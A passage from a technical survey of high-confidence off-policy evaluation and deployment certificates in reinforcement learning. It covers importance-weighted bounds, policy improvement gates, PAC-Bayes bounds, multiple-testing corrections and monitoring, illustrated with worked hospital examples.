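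The diuretic study shows how much difference this can make. The 95% interval for its reduction in mortality, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a gate needs only the lower end and can allow the full 5% there. By a normal approximation, the lower bound is then about +0.07 points, and the policy passes on 6,805 test stays, whereas the suboptimality certificate required about 2.5 billion episodes. But a gain that depends on the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided bound is weak evidence, and the hospital would have to make that choice before seeing the result.

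Steier calls off-policy evaluation "a natural deployment gate", to be used alongside coverage checks and suboptimality certificates. But a candidate that passes can still be far from the best policy. An improvement certificate also doesn't help a hospital whose records contain only one action, because those records cover only the policy already in use.

### Reweighting logged episodes

To bound a candidate's value without running it, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, weight each logged episode by how much likelier its actions are under the candidate than under the behaviour policy π_b:

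X = R × ∏ₕ π̂(aₕ | sₕ) / π_b(aₕ | sₕ).

Here R is the episode's return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average of X over many episodes approaches the candidate's value, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the candidate would take. If X can't exceed b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

V(π̂) ≥ (average of X) − b√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of episodes.

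Suppose a hospital chose between two treatments by tossing a coin, and has 2,000 one-step episodes that played no part in choosing the candidate. The candidate always gives the first treatment. Patients who received it have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the others a weight of 0, so b = 2. If the weighted returns average 0.70 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is

0.70 − 2√(ln 20 / 4,000) ≈ 0.645,

which beats a baseline of 0.60.

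If the baseline is the coin toss itself, the 0.60 is also an estimate and has its own error. *The Certification Exponent* avoids this problem by estimating the gain directly, as the average of (W − 1)R over episodes, where W is the episode's weight. In the example, (W − 1)R lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0.10. The lower bound on the gain is therefore 0.10 − 0.055 = 0.045, and the candidate still passes.

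The ratios multiply over several steps. The table varies only the number of steps, keeping the coin toss, the 2,000 episodes and the estimate of 0.70.

| Steps | Largest weight | Lower bound | Episodes needed for a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.645 | 600 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.59 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.48 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 32 | −0.18 | 153,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −27.3 | 157 million |

Returns can't be negative, so the last two bounds are useless. With two steps, the candidate already fails against a baseline of 0.60.

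Thomas and colleagues ran into the same problem in a 20-step version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Over 100,000 episodes, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316. But the policies' probabilities allowed values of more than a billion, so Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

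Their remedy is to cap each weighted return at some c. Since X is never negative, capping can only lower its average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. The bound becomes

(average of min(X, c)) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n),

where s² is the sample variance of the capped values. A low cap discards value and a high one inflates the middle term. Thomas and colleagues choose c on a twentieth of the data, because the guarantee requires a cap that doesn't depend on the episodes in the bound. In Mountain Car the best cap was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

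Capping works when the heaviest weights contribute little to the average, but in the ten-step coin-toss example they contribute all of it. Only about two of the 2,000 episodes match the candidate on every step, so the capped average is at most about 0.001c. The middle term alone subtracts 0.0043c, so no choice of c gives a bound above 0.

This method is safer than the coverage gate because it counts an unlogged action as a return of 0, the worst possible outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower bound therefore remains valid, and unlogged actions only make it harder for the candidate to pass. *The Certification Exponent* proves that nothing better is possible without further assumptions, because an operator can then certify the candidate only if it would beat the baseline even with the worst reward after every unlogged action. The protection disappears in the two cases described earlier,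 when the weights are rescaled or when rewards run from −1 to 0.

Certifying an improvement took a great deal of data in a realistic business case. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, which Adobe had fitted to real records. At each of up to 20 visits, a policy picked one of two classes of advertisement. The current policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate 0.086, a gain of about 12%. The 95% lower bound on the candidate's average was 0.077 after 2 million episodes, barely above the baseline, and 0.0803 after 5 million. Collecting that many episodes is feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day but not for a hospital.

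### High-confidence policy improvement

In a companion paper, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, build a complete gate around such bounds. The operator sets δ and a minimum acceptable value ρ₋, usually an estimate of the current policy's value. The algorithm then

1. puts a fifth of the logged episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set;
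2. searches the training set for the policy with the highest estimated value among those that it predicts will pass the test (if it predicts that none will, it takes the policy with the highest predicted lower bound);
3. computes the lower bound for that one policy on the test set;
4. returns the policy if the bound is at least ρ₋, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

The chance of returning a policy worth less than ρ₋ is at most δ, however badly the search in step 2 goes. An operator could replace that search with pessimistic value iteration or any other offline method. But the search must not use the test set, since testing even two policies on it and returning either one that passed could double the error rate.

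With few episodes, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also try restricting it to mixtures,

π_mix(a | s) = απ(a | s) + (1 − α)π₀(a | s),

and choose α by cross-validation within the training set. If the current policy takes an action 40% of the time and α = 0.5, the new policy can take it between 20% and 70% of the time. Mixing also keeps the weights down. In the ten-step example, a mixture with α = 0.2 takes the preferred action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 at each step. The largest weight is then 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, and the Hoeffding margin on 2,000 episodes falls from 28 to 0.17. With α = 0.1, it is 0.07. The hospital gives up most of the candidate's possible gain in exchange for a bound it can use.

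Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the bound. The capped inequality makes no false assumptions but is very conservative. Student's t-test assumes the average weighted return is normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the average's distribution by resampling the data. They tested all three on a distribution with a heavy upper tail, running 100,000 trials at each sample size. The capped bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Neither the t-test nor the bootstrap has a guarantee, and their error rates could exceed 5% on other distributions.

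In Mountain Car, the capped bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validated mixing. With 50 episodes and no mixing, no change ever passed. With 5,000 episodes, all three versions found an optimal policy. These episode counts are far smaller than we would expect from the theory in the previous section, partly because the current policy left a lot of room for improvement.

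Thomas and colleagues also ran an incremental version, which deploys each approved policy, collects new episodes with it and searches again. With the bootstrap, it found its first improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Across all versions, the share of wrong approvals was below 0.6% in Mountain Car and zero in a small gridworld and a marketing simulation, against an allowed 5%. The marketing result comes from ten trials, which would show no errors 60% of the time even if the true error rate were 5% per trial. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one wrong approval over k rounds can be as high as kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this bound as a correction to the original paper's figure of 2δ.

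### How much a better estimator can save

Hoeffding's inequality is crude, so part of the growth with the horizon comes from the method. *The Certification Exponent* separates that part from what no method can avoid. It considers certificates that watch episodes arrive one at a time and stop when the evidence suffices, with known logging probabilities. Any such certificate needs on average at least

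ln(1/δ) / K★

episodes. K★ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured from the true distribution of logged episodes to the nearest one in which the candidate is no better than the baseline. Only the environment may differ between the two distributions. The probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions stay the same.

In the one-step example, suppose each outcome is 0 or 1, the first treatment is worth 0.70 and the second 0.50. In the nearest world without an improvement, both are worth 0.60. This gives K★ ≈ 0.021 and a minimum of about 143 episodes for δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 600, so a better method could need roughly three-quarters less data.

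With ten steps, a world where the candidate is no improvement can match the true one except after the candidate's exact sequence of ten actions, where the return averages 0.60 instead of 0.70. Only one logged episode in 1,024 follows that sequence and could reveal the difference. K★ is therefore at most about 0.000021, and any valid certificate needs at least 142,000 episodes on average. That is about a thousandth of what Hoeffding's inequality requires, but 70 times as many as the hospital has.

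The minimum is this high because the certificate has to be valid even if outcomes depend on the whole history of the episode. An operator who assumes that the recorded state is complete can also learn from episodes that match the candidate on only some days, and so certify faster. But *The Certification Exponent* proves that if an assumption makes certification s times faster, the certificate will approve a useless candidate with probability of about δ^(1/s) in the worst environment that violates the assumption. For δ = 0.05 and a tenfold speedup, that probability is about 74%.

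The paper also describes a certificate whose median stopping time on tasks that require memory was 1.13 to 1.43 times the theoretical minimum. Three standard kinds of certificate, including one in the style of *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes or failed altogether.

*Doubly robust* estimators recover some of the loss by adding a prediction model. In the one-step case, each episode contributes

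q̂(π̂) + w(R − q̂(a)),

where q̂(a) is the model's prediction for the action in the log, q̂(π̂) its prediction for the candidate's action, and w the importance weight. The weight now multiplies only the model's error. The average is right if either the weights or the model is right. In the coin-toss example, a model that correctly predicts 0.70 for the first treatment cuts the variance per episode from 0.91 to 0.42. With a normal approximation, the margin on 2,000 episodes falls from 0.035 to 0.024.

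Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to many steps and reports mean squared errors that are often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods. (The two 2015 papers on high-confidence evaluation and improvement build their bounds on plain importance weights, although Steier attributes doubly robust corrections to them.) A more accurate estimate still needs a valid interval around it, and it can't change K★, which is the same for every estimator.

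Other methods rely more heavily on a model. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, resample the log, fit a model of the environment to each resample, and compute a lower bound from the spread of the resulting values. This method needs less data than importance sampling, but the bound is only approximate, and an error shared by all the fitted models doesn't show up in the spread. Feng, Ren and colleagues, in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, instead find the set of value functions consistent with the data and derive an interval from that set. This avoids multiplying weights over the horizon, but it requires the true value function to be among those they consider, which is the realizability assumption from earlier.

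### Intervals from generated episodes

A learned model can also generate extra episodes to add to the log. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests treating these episodes as real and proposes a correction, DR-PPI. The method fits a generative model on half of the real episodes and uses it to simulate the candidate policy. On the other half, it subtracts simulated returns from importance-weighted real returns with the same starting states, then adds the average difference to the simulated value. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

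The comparison covers a stock-ordering simulator, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and hospital records of potassium treatment. In the hospital records, the behaviour data come from patients on low doses, and the true value comes from patients on high doses.

| Domain | True value | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | Generated episodes added uncorrected | DR-PPI |
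|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | 2,746 | 1,595 to 3,133 | 2,243 to 3,163 | 2,548 to 2,748 | 1,600 to 3,101 |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | −1.68 to −0.10 | −1.67 to −0.44 | −0.002 to 0.006 | −1.45 to −0.26 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 1,814 to 2,096 | wider than 10³² | 970 to 1,122 | 1,821 to 2,103 |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 0.31 to 1.50 | wider than 10²¹ | 0.711 to 0.719 | 0.29 to 1.48 |

Uncorrected generated episodes give very narrow intervals, three of which miss the true value. A gate that relied on them would have approved the sepsis candidate against a baseline of −0.10, although the candidate's true value was −0.56. The doubly robust intervals are useless in the last two domains because the fitted value function was badly wrong, which increases the estimator's variance even though the estimator remains right on average.

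DR-PPI's interval contains the true value in every domain, but it is clearly narrower than importance sampling's only for sepsis, by about a quarter. This is partly because the simulated returns it subtracts depend only on the starting state, so they can't remove the variation from the weights over the rest of the episode. One interval per method and domain is too few to show whether DR-PPI's intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Its guarantee is for very large samples and assumes that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the candidate would.

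Mandyam and colleagues propose another method, CP-Gen, for a single starting state, such as one kind of patient. Its intervals included the true value in all four domains, but the one for stock ordering, which ran from 322 to 4,825 around a value of 2,849, was too wide to separate a good policy from a bad one.

### Three recent systems

Recent work applies high-confidence bounds to very different decisions. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies one-off choices between two treatments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method that applies a safety test to language models. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) deals with controlling buses that can leave their fixed route to pick up passengers.

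| System | What the bound limits | Data behind the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Gain in average outcome over the baseline | Held-out logged decisions, reweighted |
| HC-RLHF | Average harm score, compared with a fixed limit | Held-out prompts, which the finished model answers |
| Hi-CoLA | Average return of the new policy | The same logged trips that guided the choice of policy |

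Sawarni and colleagues' learner finds the policy that performs best on the training data and a set of others that do almost as well, and it may abstain for patients on whom these policies disagree. When it abstains, the baseline policy chooses the treatment, much as SPIBB copies the behaviour policy where data are scarce. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often the learner does so.

This makes the improvement easier to certify. For a patient whom the candidate and the baseline would treat the same way, the estimated difference is exactly 0 and adds no noise. Suppose the candidate's whole gain comes from a fifth of the patients. Leaving the rest to the baseline keeps the gain and cuts the variance of the estimated difference to about a fifth, so the test needs about a fifth of the data.

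The system prepares one candidate for each of five bonus levels and tests them in turn on held-out data. The first one passes for which

(estimated gain) − z·σ̂/√n > 0,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the estimated gain per patient. To allow for five tests at δ = 0.05, it uses z = 2.33 instead of 1.64. In more than 2,000 runs on artificial data, it approved a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more patients, it found improvements more often than high-confidence policy improvement did. With 500 or fewer, it was better to take the policy with the highest estimated value and test that one. The guarantee assumes that doctors acted only on recorded information and that every patient had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment. It doesn't extend to treatment over several days.

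HC-RLHF belongs to a family of methods called *Seldonian* algorithms, which generalise high-confidence policy improvement. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour, g, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(result) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Setting g = ρ₋ − V(π) gives the earlier algorithm. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the requirement.

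Chittepu and colleagues start from a common way of fine-tuning language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they find more helpful, and the language model learns to produce responses with high rewards. A separate cost model learns which responses people find more harmful. HC-RLHF maximises the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a deliberately large margin, below a limit. It then has the finished model answer held-out prompts, and accepts the model only if

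(average cost) + t·(standard deviation)/√m

is within the limit, where m is the number of prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution.

A language model, unlike a hospital's treatment policy, can be tested directly, because it can answer test prompts without anyone acting on the answers. The bound therefore requires no importance weights and doesn't widen with the length of the response.

The tests of the guarantee are limited. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, which is just enough to reject a failure rate above 10% at 95% confidence. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. In another experiment, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 for the safety test, Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. With one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while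 an earlier method without a safety test failed the two strictest.

The certificate also covers only the cost model's score. The cost model learns from comparisons, and adding the same constant to all its scores would fit those comparisons equally well, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. The average score can be below the limit even if a few responses are very harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, but people trying to misuse a model have reason to write different ones.

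Hi-CoLA applies the capped bound from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* to the bus problem. Kang and colleagues log trips under the current policy, make many slightly altered versions of that policy, and compute a 90% lower bound for each from the log. They train a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters, because computing it from the log is slow and is of little help in deciding how to change the policy. They then adjust the policy to raise the predicted bound, and stop when it has moved too far from the current one. They replace the current policy with the adjusted one and repeat the process.

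In a simulation with nine stops, Hi-CoLA carried an average of 63.5 passengers an hour in the worst 5% of cases, compared with 57.1 for the original policy and 62.0 for the best competing method. When the original policy left the route at random, it averaged 53.6 and Hi-CoLA averaged 63.4. Kang and colleagues also modelled a real bus route through a Chicago medical district, where performance improved steadily over training, but no one has run the policy on a real bus.

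The Chicago example also shows how slowly a policy can change under this method. The current policy stays on the fixed route 99% of the time. A new policy that left it half the time would give each logged detour a weight of 50, and an episode with two detours a weight of about 2,500. Hi-CoLA has to approach such a policy through a series of small changes, collecting new trips after each one.

Kang and colleagues call the result a "deploy-or-not certificate against a baseline". The simulations support the claim that the policies are better, but the procedure doesn't justify the stated 90% confidence. The capped bound is valid for a policy chosen without looking at the episodes used to calculate it, but Hi-CoLA searches for the policy with the highest bound on a single log. The search also relies on a network that can make errors. Kang and colleagues describe no separate test of the final policy,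 but they could add one by setting aside part of the log before the search and computing the final policy's bound on that part once.

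## Keeping a certificate valid through search, retries and deployment

Hi-CoLA's search for a policy invalidated its 90% bound. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) point out in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that most work on off-policy evaluation doesn't cover such cases, because it deals with a fixed policy and a learned policy depends on the data.

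### Why the winner's bound fails

A lower bound L at level δ satisfies Pr(V(π) < L(π)) ≤ δ for each policy π separately. A search over k policies returns the one with the highest L, which may be a good policy or one whose estimate is too high. If any of the k bounds is wrong, the search may return the policy with that bound, so the chance of a wrong certificate can be as high as kδ.

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true value of 0.60, the same as the current policy, and a team has 1,000 returns of 0 or 1 for each. If the tests are independent and each wrongly passes its candidate 5% of the time, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.015, and the highest of the 20 estimates is 0.629 on average. A 95% lower bound based on the normal approximation subtracts only about 0.025, so the winner's lower bound is, on average,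 still above the current policy's value.

Subtracting the Hoeffding margin of 0.039 cuts the chance of a false pass to about 12%. With 200 candidates, however, that chance is 71%, and an optimiser compares far more policies than that.

### What the remedies cost

The table gives the margin that each remedy subtracts from an estimate based on 1,000 returns between 0 and 1, with δ = 0.05. Importance weights of up to b would multiply every margin by b.

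| Remedy | What the team may choose after seeing the results | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: one policy, fixed in advance | 0.039 |
| Learn from 500 returns, test on 500 | Any policy learned from the first 500 | 0.055 |
| Divide δ by 20 | One of 20 listed policies | 0.055 |
| Divide δ by a million | One of a million listed policies | 0.092 |
| Divide δ by 2⁶⁰⁰ | Any deterministic policy for 60 states, two actions and ten steps | 0.46 |
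| PAC-Bayes, policy favoured in advance | One of a million listed policies | 0.071 |
| PAC-Bayes, any other policy | One of a million listed policies | 0.104 |

Dividing δ by the number of tests widens the margin only slightly because the margin depends on δ through the square root of a logarithm. The team must list the tested policies before seeing the returns used in the tests, and the list must include every policy whose result could have affected the choice, even those the team discarded.

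When δ = 1/20, holding out half the data for the test widens the margin exactly as much as dividing δ by 20 to cover 20 candidates, because halving n has the same effect as doubling ln(1/δ). With more than 20 candidates, the held-out test has the smaller margin. It also works for policies that nobody had listed in advance, but it leaves the optimiser only half the data to learn from.

A *uniform* bound avoids the split by limiting the evaluation error of every policy in a class at once. Yin and colleagues derive such bounds for a method that fits a model of the environment to counts and computes each policy's value in that model. Evaluating one fixed policy to within an error of ε needs on the order of H²/(dₘε²) episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode and dₘ is the smallest nonzero occupancy in the data. With S states, their bound is H³S/(dₘε²) for all deterministic policies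 and H⁴S/(dₘε²) for all policies. For ten steps and 60 states, these bounds are 600 and 6,000 times the number of episodes for one policy.

Bounding the error only for policies that look nearly optimal in the fitted model takes H³/(dₘε²) episodes, ten times as many as for one policy, and no method can improve on that rate. If the error is at most ε for every policy, the one that looks best falls at most 2ε short of the true best, because its value may be overestimated by ε and the best policy's value underestimated by ε. But the log must contain every state that any policy can reach. The rates also omit constants and logarithms, so they don't give a number to compare with the tolerance.

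The upper-minus-lower certificate from earlier allows for a search over policies, because its margins hold for all states and actions at once, but not for a search over ways of describing the problem. If a team groups patients into states in 20 different ways and reports the smallest certificate, it has to divide δ by 20 when computing each one.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the choice of prior

Dividing δ equally treats every policy on the list alike. PAC-Bayes bounds let a team assign more of δ to the policies it expects to choose. Before seeing the data, the team fixes a *prior* P, a probability distribution over policies. After seeing the data, it may choose any other distribution Q, called the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

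E_Q[V(π)] ≥ E_Q[V̂(π)] − √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where V̂ is the estimated value from n returns between 0 and 1, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. This is a simplified form of the bound in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* by Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025). Steier prints a similar inequality as an upper limit on the expected return, which can't justify deployment. It becomes a lower limit if the operator applies it to a loss, such as 1 minus the return.

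In the table's example, the prior assigns 5% to each of ten policies close to current practice and splits the remaining 50% evenly among the rest of the million. If Q puts all its weight on one policy, the divergence is ln(1/P(π)), which is 3.0 for any of the ten and 14.5 for any other policy. The margin therefore falls from 0.092 to 0.071 if the chosen policy is one of the ten, and rises to 0.104 otherwise.

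The bound holds even if the prior is a poor guess, whereas the conclusions of ordinary Bayesian methods depend on a correct prior. *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) stresses this difference and introduced the first such bound for learning from a fixed batch of data with function approximation. In the paper's experiments, the method used informative priors and ignored misleading ones.

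*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) suggests the behaviour policy as a natural centre for the prior. The penalty then grows as the learned policy moves away from current practice. A team can also fit the prior to one part of the data and compute the bound on another. Tasdighi and colleagues repeat this over several parts, giving each an equal share of δ, and their certificates for simulated walking robots became tighter with more parts. But they computed those certificates from test episodes run with the finished policy, and a hospital working only from records doesn't have such episodes.

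The guarantee covers the average over Q. If Q includes many policies, that average describes the hospital's results only if the hospital draws a new policy for each patient. A single policy drawn once and used for everyone could do worse than the average. When policies have continuous parameters and the prior is spread over them, Q can't concentrate on a single policy, because its divergence from the prior would be infinite.

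PAC-Bayes doesn't solve the problem of large importance weights either. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) assume that weighted rewards stay within the original reward range, if necessary by clipping the weights. Like the cap on weighted returns described earlier, clipping keeps the bound valid. But in the coin-toss example, clipping a weight of 2 to 1 would lower the estimate from 0.70 to 0.35, and the candidate would fail against a baseline of 0.60.

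Zitouni and colleagues report informative certificates on several simulated control tasks. They describe earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning as too loose to be informative over long horizons. Their algorithm uses the bound to guide exploration during training, so it isn't an offline method. The bound applies only to the value of the learned policies, so it can support an improvement certificate but not a suboptimality certificate.

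### Choosing settings without live trials

Learning algorithms have settings that someone must choose, such as the size of a penalty or of a neural network. In the SPIBB gridworld, a small change in one penalty setting left the agent stuck in the middle of the grid. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that existing offline methods rely on undocumented live trials to tune such settings. In these trials, researchers train a policy on the log, run it in the environment, adjust the settings and train again.

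Suppose researchers try 50 settings in live trials and report the best result. A certificate computed from an untouched part of the log could still be valid, since the trials didn't use it. But the researchers can't claim that the log alone was enough to find the policy. A hospital that can't run 50 policies on patients has no reason to expect the same performance.

An alternative is to score each setting on held-out records, but a single split can be misleading, as the worst policy in the diuretic study showed. In 2022, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues proposed using repeated splits in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*. They split the log in half at random five times, train every combination of algorithm and settings on one half, and score it on the other. They then use the whole log to retrain the combination with the best average score.

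In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 patients and up to 540 combinations, the policy chosen using repeated splits scored 6.75. The best available policy scored 7.86, and the one chosen by fivefold cross-validation scored −1.92. In another version with 200 patients, the policy chosen using repeated splits scored −7.85, although −1.94 was achievable. With 5,000 patients, repeated splits did only slightly better than a single split.

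Retraining on all the data leaves no unused records for estimating the final policy's value, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. A certificate computed before retraining applies to the earlier policy, which the hospital won't deploy.

Fellows and colleagues try to use the log both to choose settings and to predict performance. Their method, SOReL, fits an ensemble of models to the log and trains a policy across all of them. The predicted value is the median return in simulated episodes. SOReL chooses the models' settings by minimising the *posterior information loss*, which measures how far the models are from the true environment. For a common type of model, this loss equals the prediction error plus the disagreement among the models. The two parts should be small and roughly equal, since a large error with little disagreement means that the models agree on wrong predictions. SOReL then picks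 the remaining settings by predicted value.

On a simulated running robot, SOReL's predictions were off by 120 on average, compared with 470 for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that fits a value function to the log. On a hopping robot, the errors were 70 and 550. The running robot figures exclude datasets where SOReL's diagnostic flagged the prediction as unreliable. Excluding them is reasonable if an operator would heed the warning, but it limits the comparison to the easier cases. Fellows and colleagues also collected the datasets themselves to ensure broad coverage, which few hospital logs have.

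A policy's shortfall is provably at most 2R_max·√(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ))), where R_max is the largest possible shortfall, γ is the discount factor on later rewards, and I is the largest information loss over all policies. With γ = 0.99, I must fall below about 0.003 before this bound is smaller than R_max. I also depends on the prediction error in states that policies would visit, but the operator can measure that error only in logged states. The information loss is therefore a useful diagnostic but not a suboptimality certificate.

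A companion method, TOReL, uses predicted values to rank the settings of other algorithms. Its predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On four robot-control tasks, a method that tuned settings through live trials needed 5,000 to 36,000 extra samples to match TOReL, and on a fifth it didn't catch up within its budget. An operator can't check the correlation on a new problem without running the policies. Both methods choose the settings with the highest predicted value, so that prediction is likely to be too high, and the operator still needs a bound from records that weren't used to make the choice.

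### Sharing the failure probability over attempts

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) tests a policy repeatedly while it learns. In each round, the procedure requests new episodes, adds some to the training data and uses the rest to compute a 95% lower bound on the learned policy's value. It deploys the learned policy as soon as this bound exceeds the current policy's value. On the Mountain Car task, each of ten rounds used 20 new episodes for training and 280 for testing. With one learning algorithm, the procedure approved the policy in round four using either a model-based or a doubly robust estimator. Weighted importance sampling never detected an improvement.

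Each round uses new test episodes, so its bound is valid on its own, apart from the bootstrap's approximation. But the procedure uses δ = 0.05 in every round and stops at the first pass. If ten successive candidates are no better than the current policy, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that single bounds were too high no more than 5% of the time in their simulations, but that figure doesn't cover repeated rounds.

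In a study of sepsis records, the researchers had too few patients for a new test set in each round, so they reused the same one, which they acknowledge creates a multiple-testing problem. Because the policies were learned only from the training set, dividing δ by the number of rounds would have accounted for the repeated tests. The bound from weighted importance sampling didn't show an improvement over the doctors, but the doubly robust bound indicated one. A team that picks the estimator after seeing both results is also searching over estimators.

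Steier's gate invites retries too, since every remedy the survey recommends after a refusal leads to another test. Steier gives no rule for adjusting δ. A simple one is to give attempt j the share

δⱼ = δ / (j(j + 1)).

The shares add up to δ however many attempts follow, so the team doesn't have to set a maximum in advance.

| Attempt | Share of δ = 0.05 | Margin with 1,000 new returns | New returns for a margin of 0.039 |
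|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 1,230 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.049 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 0.052 | 1,830 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.055 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.062 | 2,570 |

After a refusal, the team can add the old test records to its training data, but it then needs new records for the next test. Before seeing their results, it must also decide how many to collect.

Small shares of δ are a problem for the bootstrap. Abdelwahed and colleagues resample the data B times, sort the estimates from lowest to highest and use the one in position δB as the bound. They set B to 2,000 for most estimators, so the bound at δ = 0.05 is the 100th lowest estimate. With the tenth attempt's share of δ, the position would be 0.9, which is before the first estimate. More resamples would raise the position above 1, but the bootstrap's errors are hardest to check this far into the tail.

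### Bounds that allow stopping at any time

A team may want to check the results after every episode instead of in planned batches. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this because, as *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) explains, they are valid only at sample sizes fixed in advance. If the team recomputes an ordinary 95% bound after every episode and can wait indefinitely, the bound will eventually show an improvement even when the candidate is exactly as good as the current policy.

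A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … such that

Pr(V(π) ≥ Lₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

The team can then stop at any time, for any reason. Applying the schedule above to every sample size is one way to build such a sequence, but it raises the margin at 1,000 returns from 0.039 to 0.092. Checking only at 125, 250, 500, 1,000 returns and so on, doubling each time, gives a margin of 0.055 at 1,000.

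Betting is often more efficient. To test whether a candidate is worth more than 0.60, the team starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it by 7/6 after every success and by 3/4 after every failure. If the true success rate is 0.60, the expected factor is 0.6 × 7/6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. If the rate is lower, the capital shrinks on average. In both cases, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so the team can approve the candidate once that happens. If the true rate is 0.70, this takes around 140 patients.

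The same approach works on logged data with importance-weighted returns. These returns are never negative, so a suitable bet keeps the capital from going negative however large the weights become, and the team doesn't need to know the largest possible weight. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses betting to build bounds for single-step decisions. In its experiments, these bounds were not much wider than bounds for a fixed sample size, but theoretical results on their width were still missing.

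A confidence sequence lets the team check one candidate repeatedly. If the team changes the candidate after a refusal, it must start a new sequence with its own share of δ.

### Monitoring after release

Steier recommends keeping the certificate as an "ongoing monitor" in online settings and halting deployment if it rises above the tolerance, because a rise can indicate a change in the environment. The original per-episode certificates allow continuous checks, but their guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same. If it does, a fixed policy's suboptimality is constant, so a valid bound from March still applies in June even if June's certificate is larger.

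In the simulation by Dann and colleagues, the certificates jumped when unfamiliar contexts became common, because the program had little data about them. A change in how familiar patients respond to treatment is harder to detect.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records for each of two treatments, with success rates of 0.70 and 0.60, and deploys the better one. With δ = 0.05 split across the upper and lower limits for both treatments, each margin is 0.015 and the certificate is 0.030. The deployed treatment's success rate then drops to 0.50, perhaps because an infection has become resistant, so the policy is now 0.10 worse than the best one.

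After 500 more patients, the average over all records is still 0.69, and the certificate has fallen to 0.029 because there are more records. The certificate starts to rise only after about 9,200 patients and exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 after about 17,000.

Using only recent records wouldn't solve this. The deployed policy gives everyone the same treatment, so the other treatment would have no recent records and its upper bound would return to 1. The certificate would then be above 0.30 even if nothing had changed.

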